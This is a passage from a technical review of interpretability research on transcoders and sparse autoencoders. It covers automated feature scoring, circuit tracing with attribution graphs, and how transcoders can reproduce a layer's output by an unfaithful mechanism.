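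*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared three automatic scoring methods with human scores. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human scores, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

Paulo and colleagues used all three to compare transcoders with SAEs. They gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages for each feature, chosen to cover both weak and strong activations. The same model scored its description on 50 new passages that activated the feature and 50 that did not. They tested about 500 features from each network this way, but only 50 in the simulation test, which takes more compute. All the networks in the table have 32 active features per token.

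| Model | Network | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.28 | 1.10% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 0.46 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.47 | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 0.35 | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.44 | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders also beat SAEs on every score in Pythia-410M and Llama 3.2 1B. The descriptions of transcoder features remained more accurate on passages with weak activations, which suggests that these features have a consistent meaning over more of their activation range. Paulo and colleagues recommend that researchers switch from SAEs trained on MLP outputs to skip transcoders.

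These gaps are much wider than the near-tie in the blind comparison, perhaps partly because the two studies used different SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues compared their transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP layer's input, while Paulo and colleagues used SAEs trained on its output. A transcoder computes its features from the input. If the input is easier to describe than the output, an SAE trained on the input might score just as well. Neither study tested the readability of both kinds of SAE, so the transcoder's advantage may come from using the layer's input rather than from learning to imitate the layer.

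### How far to trust the scores

Automated scores depend heavily on details of the scoring procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features from two language models repeatedly while changing the text corpus, the random choice of passages, the explainer or the wording of the description. On every measure, these changes together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores in Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages from the same corpus accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and a feature's score could change a lot when only the wording of its description changed.

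The choice of passages matters most when scores are used to pick out individual features. When van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten features with the best detection scores, lists from two random samples of passages overlapped about as much as random lists would. Averages were steadier, and the average detection score in Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora.

Paulo and colleagues compared averages and used one procedure for all their networks. In Pythia-160M, the detection scores of their SAE and skip transcoder differed by about 11 points, roughly three times that range. This comparison is rough because the two studies calculate detection scores differently, but it suggests that the gap in that model is real. The gap of about 4 points in Gemma 2 2B is less certain.

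Another problem is that the test passages can reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing tests of 500 SAE features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with descriptions and scores. The passages that activated a feature were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked. It was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over passages that activated the feature and passages that did not, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions.

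Chen had to reconstruct some of the data behind that figure, because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. When Chen assumed random marks in the passages that did not activate the feature, the rule's accuracy fell to 88%. There is also little evidence that language models use the pattern. In the few cases where the middle token suggested the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. The finding is mainly a reason to report how well a rule that ignores the description does on the same passages. It doesn't readily explain the gap between transcoders and SAEs, since a flaw in the test passages would probably help both.

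### Scoring without descriptions

A consistent feature can also get a low score because the explainer describes it poorly, or because people can recognise its meaning but can't easily put it into a sentence. Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the description from the test in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Both work at EleutherAI, which also builds widely used software for automated scoring.

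Their main method, intruder detection, is to find the odd one out among five short passages. Four activate the feature at a similar strength, and one, the intruder, doesn't activate it at all. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The tokens where the feature is active are highlighted in the four passages, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that highlighting alone doesn't identify it.

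Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85), although it usually scored them somewhat lower. This correlation is higher than the agreement reported for description-based scores, which makes the method a promising replacement for them. However, the sample was small, and the human raters had designed the test.

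They also tried a method that takes less compute and needs no large language model. It converts each passage to a vector with a small embedding model and checks whether passages that activate the feature lie close together. For most activation strengths, this did little better than guessing, and its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. One likely reason is that the embedding model captures the passage as a whole, while a feature often depends on one particular token.

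Intruder detection could be used on transcoders without any changes, but Paulo and Belrose tested only SAEs.

### Do high scores show that a feature is real?

A feature can be easy to describe without being a unit the language model uses. Text is full of regularities, and even a large set of arbitrary directions will pick up some of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a preprint from February 2026, tests this by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. If the usual scores show that an SAE has found real features, these SAEs should score much lower than normal ones.

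There were three kinds. The first had a frozen decoder, so every feature wrote in a random direction. The second had a frozen encoder, so every feature read a random direction, and training could adjust only its threshold and what it wrote. In the third, which had a "soft-frozen" decoder, training could change each decoder vector but had to keep its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million tokens of training text.

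The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with about 160 active features per token. Probing measures how well the single best feature for a concept, such as positive sentiment, can classify texts. Editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
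|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a detection test using feature descriptions written by GPT-4o-mini, 200 features from the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and those from the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. The preprint concludes that the frozen SAEs match the trained ones, and that current measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

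"Match" is too strong a word for some of these results. Over three training runs each, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen ones in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The preprint's headline figures are also the best frozen results for each measure, and they come from different kinds of frozen SAE. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the figures for variance explained and editing come from the soft-frozen one.

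The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to the start. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore move a soft-frozen vector a long way towards a real concept. The encoder is also free to learn in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs, and it determines when features activate, which is all a detection score measures.

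The frozen encoder is a fairer test of readability because each of its features actually reads a random direction. About 30% of these features still scored above 0.7. The objection therefore holds in a weaker form. A good description score for one feature is poor evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model, but a high average over many features is harder to get by chance.

The study applies only indirectly to transcoders, because it tested only SAEs and does not claim that its numbers carry over. But the scores that favour transcoders come from the same kind of test, and nobody has shown how a transcoder with a frozen encoder would do on it. Features can be compared with a model's true units only if those units are known. Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison on a model with known units, and transcoders did better than SAEs on every measure, with every form of sparsity they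 tried.

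## Tracing circuits through transcoders

To find circuits using readable features, researchers need to work out how strongly one feature affects another. With SAEs, this calculation has to include the MLP layer's neurons. A transcoder replaces the whole layer, so researchers can do the calculation without the neurons.

### How much one feature adds to another

Take a feature in a later layer, with encoder vector e and bias b. If its MLP layer reads the vector x, the feature's activation is

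ReLU(e · x + b)

The vector x is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote, so e · x is also a sum, with one term for each part. The term for an earlier MLP layer is the dot product of e with that layer's output. A transcoder approximates this output as a sum of decoder vectors dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's activation zᵢ, plus a constant. An earlier feature i therefore adds

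zᵢ · (dᵢ · e)

to the later feature's reading. The activation zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product dᵢ · e comes from the trained weights alone, so it is the same for every text.

For example, suppose e is (1, 0, 2), b is −3, and the only input comes from two earlier features, A and B. Feature A writes (2, 1, 1), which gives a connection strength of 4. Feature B writes (0, 3, −1), which gives −2.

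| Text | Activation of A | Activation of B | Reading of later feature | Its activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 + 0 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

A researcher can predict from the strengths 4 and −2 that A promotes the later feature and B suppresses it, whatever the text. How much each connection matters in a given text depends on the activations.

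The same calculation works for tokens. The dot product of a token's starting vector with e measures how strongly that token directly drives the feature. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Without looking at any text, they could guess that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

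An attention head copies information from an earlier position by multiplying the vector there by a fixed matrix M and then by an attention weight α. A feature at the earlier position therefore contributes z · α · (e · M · d) to a later feature. The weight α depends on the text in a complicated way, so Dunefsky and colleagues treat it as a constant equal to its value for the text they are studying. To trace a circuit, they work backwards from one feature, finding the earlier features and heads that contribute most to it and repeating the step for each of those.

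### Choosing a later year in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues tried this on a behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small usually continues with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had shown that MLP layer 10 (counting from 0, so the second to last) is important for this and had examined its neurons.

The transcoder study used all 100 prompts of this form, with starting years from 1700 to 1799. The circuit begins with first-layer features that respond to two-digit numbers. An attention head in layer 9 carries their information to the last position, where it activates features in layer 10. The three layer-10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts each respond to a range of starting years and raise the probability of the years that follow. The fixed connection strengths also support this circuit.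 Features for two-digit numbers were among the first-layer features most strongly connected to layer 10 through that head, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

To test whether it takes fewer features than neurons to describe the layer, the team kept only the k features or neurons with the most variable activations and set the rest to zero. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones. When the team kept fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance.

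Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. This feature raised the probability of all years about equally, and removing it recovered much of the lost performance. But the team identified it only after seeing the drop, and even the complete transcoder did not match the original layer on this task. The study gives a plausible short account of what layer 10 does, but leaves part of the layer's behavior unexplained.

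### Cross-layer transcoders

Tracing a circuit through one transcoder per layer often produces long chains of near-duplicate features. In many models, residual stream vectors get longer from layer to layer. Each part of the model rescales the vector before reading it, so information written early becomes fainter unless later layers write it again. Each of those layers' transcoders then needs its own feature for the same concept.

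Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge these repetitions. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If aₖ holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, the prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

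ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · aₖ

with the sum over all layers k up to and including ℓ. The prediction at one layer depends on features from all earlier layers, so the researchers train the whole set together. They minimise the squared errors summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strong activations.

With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a single early feature can replace a chain of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT's path used only features at layer 1. The average path from the prompt's tokens to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the CLT may skip some steps that the model actually takes.

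For a model with L layers, a CLT needs roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as separate transcoders with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. They found that CLTs still matched or outperformed separate transcoders given the same training compute, because CLTs need fewer features.

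### The replacement model

The replacement model substitutes the CLT's predictions for the output of every MLP layer and leaves the attention layers unchanged. Errors can build up because each layer now receives the output of earlier approximations.

The team tested this on an 18-layer research model with CLTs of up to 10 million features. The largest had about 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Using this CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. Even so, a replacement model that often predicts a different token can't by itself explain the original.

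For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They add back the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the CLT's prediction, and they freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors used in normalisation at the values they had when the original model ran on that prompt. These added differences guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

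Freezing makes each feature's reading a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and correction terms, as in the three-text example above.

### A graph for one prompt

An attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the correction terms (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them.

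Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges. For example, if a token supplies half of a feature's input and that feature supplies 40% of the output's input, this path gives the token an influence of 0.2. With A as the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence over all paths is

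A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The pruned graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the correct place in the acronym, and these activate features that promote "DAG". Other features activate when the text is inside an acronym. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where the model attends.

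The researchers did part of this simplification by hand. For instance, they merged three features that respond to "Digital" because only the initial D matters here. They also tried grouping features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

Error nodes limit how much of the computation a graph can explain. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". With the CLT, 61% of the influence on this output came from the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% with separate transcoders. The rest came from error nodes. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't explain why the model refused.

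### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers change features in the original model to check whether the graph holds there too. Ameisen and colleagues did this for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5.

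The team reversed the sign of the activations for "ends in 6". The features on the last-digit path became much weaker, those for the sum's size hardly changed, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because reversing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched 6 + 6. In both cases only the last digit of the answer changed, which supports the claim that the model computes the tens digit and the last digit partly separately.

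Some of the agreement in such tests is automatic. The researchers held attention patterns fixed and added the same decoder vectors they had used to calculate the edges, so the first step of a path was almost certain to respond as predicted, and only the later steps were a real test. They also often had to set features to negative values to get a clear effect, and they chose the range of layers where the effect was largest.

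In a broader test, the team switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72. The graphs' predictions were much less accurate for features many layers later.

### What frozen attention leaves out

When attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the mechanism, in which attention heads attend to what followed earlier occurrences of the current word and copy it.

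The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended shows Claude 3.5 Haiku answering "B" because of a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found features that activate on correct answers and confirmed that they matter, but could only guess at how these features direct attention. They describe many graphs of this kind as essentially useless.

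They also suggest splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Before attention weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the score that determines how much position t attends to position s has the form xₜ · Q · xₛ, where xₜ and xₛ are the vectors at those positions and Q is a fixed matrix. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at t with a feature at s. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 terms for every pair of positions and every head. Several heads may also jointly perform one function, so studying each head separately could be misleading.

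Later studies have explained attention in particular cases. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces how Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, completes rhyming couplets. Some features that activate near the end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme are active. The researchers showed this by changing the second-line features. But *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still holds attention fixed when tracing how models store and retrieve facts.

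Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what kept those features inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented name, but this method works only when a researcher already suspects what to compare.

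### Reading weights without a prompt

The connection strengths don't depend on the text, so in principle researchers could list them all and read the model's circuits without any prompt. But most of the list is noise. Millions of features write to a residual stream with only a few thousand channels, so nearly every pair has a nonzero connection strength, even if the two features are never active together.

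Even the largest connection strengths can be misleading. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, but among ten million of them the largest dot product with a given direction would be about 0.11, so a real connection of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance. In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest positive connections joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

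One remedy is to multiply each connection strength by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. This made the strongest connections of a feature for naming games much easier to understand. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the method gives their connection a weight of zero.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied the problem in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, which is small enough to measure directly. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the model's MLP layer, then rewrote the model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They call a connection an interference weight if it has no useful effect or makes predictions worse.

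For example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections normally outweigh it, so it has little effect on the model's predictions, but a researcher who looked only at the largest weight would wrongly expect the model to predict "utions".

The team measured each connection's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of the KL divergence that removing the connection would cause. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the connection is removed, so it is negative for harmful connections. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a connection helps. Nearly all of the most effective connections were helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were a mixture.

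Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of connections by size, starting with the smallest, raised the loss far more.

The remaining 30% still amounts to about 99 million connections, about 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Cutting the connections to roughly that number of parameters badly damaged the model's predictions. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections were helpful on average, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of choosing which to remove would make the model much sparser. They estimated that 2.4% of the connections could provide 90% of the total helpfulness, but this ignores how removals interact. They think a different set of units may be needed. Some of their transcoder's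 features were also polysemantic, so a better transcoder might give a sparser result.

### Open tools and transcoders

Researchers outside the large AI companies can now do this kind of tracing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for open models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia. The library computes attribution graphs, displays them and lets users set features to chosen values. It works with both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders.

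The main open releases include per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 163,840 features for each MLP layer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) provides transcoders for Gemma 3. Mao and colleagues used the ones for the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models. Open transcoders for much larger models are still scarce.

### Testing for planning in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published in April 2026, uses the Qwen-3 transcoders to study whether a model chooses a word before writing it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a" because of the word that follows, it must already represent "accountant".

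The researchers used 458 such descriptions, of which 105 required "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Qwen-3 14B chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. In its graphs, features for the planned word, such as "accountant", activated other features that promote "a" or "an".

The team then edited the planned word's features in the original model, setting them to zero where the model had chosen correctly and multiplying their activations by five where it had failed. On examples that required "an", zeroing the features made the models less accurate, and amplifying them made the models much more accurate. Amplifying random features by the same factor did not help. Neither change had much effect on examples that required "a", perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and needs no plan.

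The planned word seems to act at least partly through other features, as the graphs suggest. A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" feature's decoder vector happens to raise the probability of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers froze all other features while changing the planned word's features. The effects were much weaker, and increasing the activations now hurt as often as it helped.

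The models showed little planning over longer distances. In the couplet experiments, the team suppressed the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then often ended the second line with the new rhyme, at best about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to it were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words had been, so there was little sign that the models built the line to fit the rhyme.

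## How a transcoder can give the right output by the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can copy an MLP layer's output almost perfectly while computing it differently. Similarly, two programs can sort lists of whole numbers from 1 to 100 in different ways. A search program repeatedly finds the smallest number left and moves it to a new list. A tally program counts how often each number from 1 to 100 occurs, then writes each number that many times, in order. Both programs give the same output for every such list, but only the search program can correctly sort a list that contains 250.

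An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it follows the steps the model takes. Low reconstruction error shows only that the outputs agree on the data tested. Ameisen and colleagues measure faithfulness by making the same change inside the original model and its replacement, then comparing how they respond. Georg Lange, who studies cross-layer transcoders, points out that even agreement on new inputs isn't enough to show faithfulness. For example, two programs can multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Either method could be used to predict a program's outputs, but only one describes how that program works.

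### Memorising a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a small example of a transcoder that learns the wrong mechanism. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the ordinary training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the two features per coordinate that the formula suggests.

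Olah then set 5% of the inputs to the same vector, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a feature that activates on p and writes p, and the features for the first three coordinates changed so that they stayed inactive on p. The original layer does nothing special with p, so the transcoder created this "datapoint feature" by memorising the repeated input.

A three-coordinate version with hand-chosen weights shows why training can prefer this solution. The faithful transcoder has the six features ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ). The memorising transcoder replaces ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), changes ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃) in the same way, and adds a seventh feature, ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 5), which writes (1, 1, 1).

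| Input | Correct output | Active features, faithful | Memorising transcoder's output | Active features, memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0.6, 0.6) | 3 |

Suppose the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ for each active feature. On the repeated input, the penalty is 3λ for the faithful transcoder and λ for the memorising one. If that input makes up 5% of the data, memorising it lowers the average penalty per input by 0.05 · 2λ = 0.1λ.

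The memorising transcoder pays for this with errors and extra active features elsewhere. Suppose each coordinate is nonzero in only 1% of the other inputs. About 1.5% of those inputs then have one negative coordinate and two zeros, as in the last row of the table. They add an average squared error of 0.24 and two unnecessary features, so the cost is about

0.95 · 0.015 · (0.24 + 2λ) ≈ 0.0034 + 0.029λ

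With λ = 0.1, memorising saves 0.01 and costs about 0.006, so the unfaithful transcoder has the lower loss. With λ = 0.01, it saves 0.001 and costs about 0.004, so the faithful one wins. (Inputs with two or more nonzero coordinates are too rare to change either result.)

Memorising the repeated input reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to λ times the share of repeated data. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both, that their product determined whether datapoint features formed. Olah's penalty levels off for strong activations, so it roughly counts active features. With an ordinary L1 penalty, weighted by the length of each decoder vector, memorising would still reduce the penalty on the repeated input, from 3λ to about 1.73λ.

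### Comparing Jacobians

The mismatch shows up in the Jacobian even at p, where both transcoders give the right output. If x₁ rises by 0.01, the original layer's first output rises by 0.01 and the others stay the same. In the memorising transcoder, all three outputs rise by 0.02. Its Jacobian has a 2 in every position, while the original's has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to the training loss:

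‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

At p this term is 0 for the faithful transcoder and 3 · 1² + 6 · 2² = 27 for the memorising one. Computing full Jacobians for a real layer would take far too much compute, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the products. For the memorising transcoder in the three-coordinate example, the squared difference between the products is 75 for two of the eight vectors with entries of ±1 and 11 for the other six, so the average is again 27.

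Adding this term removed the datapoint feature in Olah's experiment, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can also get around an L1 penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features change the Jacobian a lot but add little to the penalty because they are barely active.

A perfect match between the two Jacobians may not be desirable either. If the original layer spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian includes small effects from those other concepts. A transcoder that matched it perfectly would copy this interference. Olah describes the whole note as preliminary and asks readers to have little confidence in its claims.

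### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

Olah also gives a reason to expect only limited divergence from the model's mechanism. A per-layer transcoder has to match the model's state after every layer, using only one nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom, because its early features can write directly to later layers' outputs.

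In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, Lange and colleagues built a small model to test this. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

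i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only when both pairs differ. The model therefore needs two steps, and the second depends on the result of the first.

The team trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote i directly to the second layer's output. Another four activated on pairs that don't differ. The CLT had learned a lookup table, and in its graph the inputs determine i without going through e, f, g and h. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, learned second-layer features that take these four intermediate values as inputs.

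The sparsity penalty helps explain the difference. For a feature with activation a, Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty proportional to

tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a)

where c is a constant and W_dec joins the feature's decoder vectors for all layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the joined vector has length √2, or about 1.41. Using a separate feature for each layer would give two lengths of 1. With c · a = 1, the penalties are tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89 for the shared feature and 2 · tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 for the separate ones. A TopK CLT counts only active features, so writing to more layers adds nothing to the count.

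This discount also lets a CLT merge chains of duplicate features, as with the seven Copenhagen features described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues give that prompt as a possible case of unfaithfulness. With per-layer transcoders, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If this exchange also happens in the original model, the shorter graph omits a real part of the computation.

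### Evidence from real models

Lange and colleagues then looked for signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 small. Their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. On dozens of prompts in Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the most likely next token in CLT graphs came from features in the first two layers. In the per-layer graphs, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

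One would expect these patterns if CLTs skip steps, but correctly merging duplicates would also move features to earlier layers. In the Gemma comparison, different teams trained the CLT and the per-layer transcoders, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

Gemma 2 2B completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which raise the probability of another such verb. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell" in the real licence and shifted its predictions in an invented licence towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

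The researchers found no equivalent features in the CLT graph, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The per-layer graph suggested that it combined memorisation with general grammar. The suppression results suggest that the grammar features matter, but they don't show how much of the original computation goes through them. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case.

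### When the wrong mechanism wins

Every transcoder is trained under sparsity pressure, and transcoders often have spare width because researchers deliberately give them many more features than the layer has neurons. How much width a shortcut needs depends on the task. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the model could use 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second. A lookup table with one feature for each combination that gives a yes would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, features. Long computations over many possible inputs may therefore require too many features for a lookup table to replace them.

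The memorisation Olah describes requires repeated data, but skipped steps appeared even when the toy model saw each of its 16 inputs equally often. Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as licences, but any single passage is far rarer than the 5% in Olah's experiment. However, replacing dozens of active features with one improves sparsity more than replacing three. The toy model therefore can't show how common a passage must be before a transcoder memorises it, and Olah reports no measurements on language models. Language models also memorise text themselves, and a datapoint feature for such text could be faithful.

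Having to imitate the layer narrows the range of mechanisms a transcoder can learn but doesn't leave only one, because inputs that are rare in training can have little effect on the loss. Korznikov and colleagues are more optimistic in *Sparse Transformer*, their study of a model with known units. They argue that a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour across its inputs and so can't use the unfaithful solutions available to an SAE. Olah's example shows that this claim is too strong.

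Addition may be an example in a large model. The "6 + 9" feature described earlier is one entry in a lookup table for last digits. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues note in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that models may instead arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can add them. The transcoder's lookup table could then predict the right digits while missing the structure the model uses.

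### Remedies

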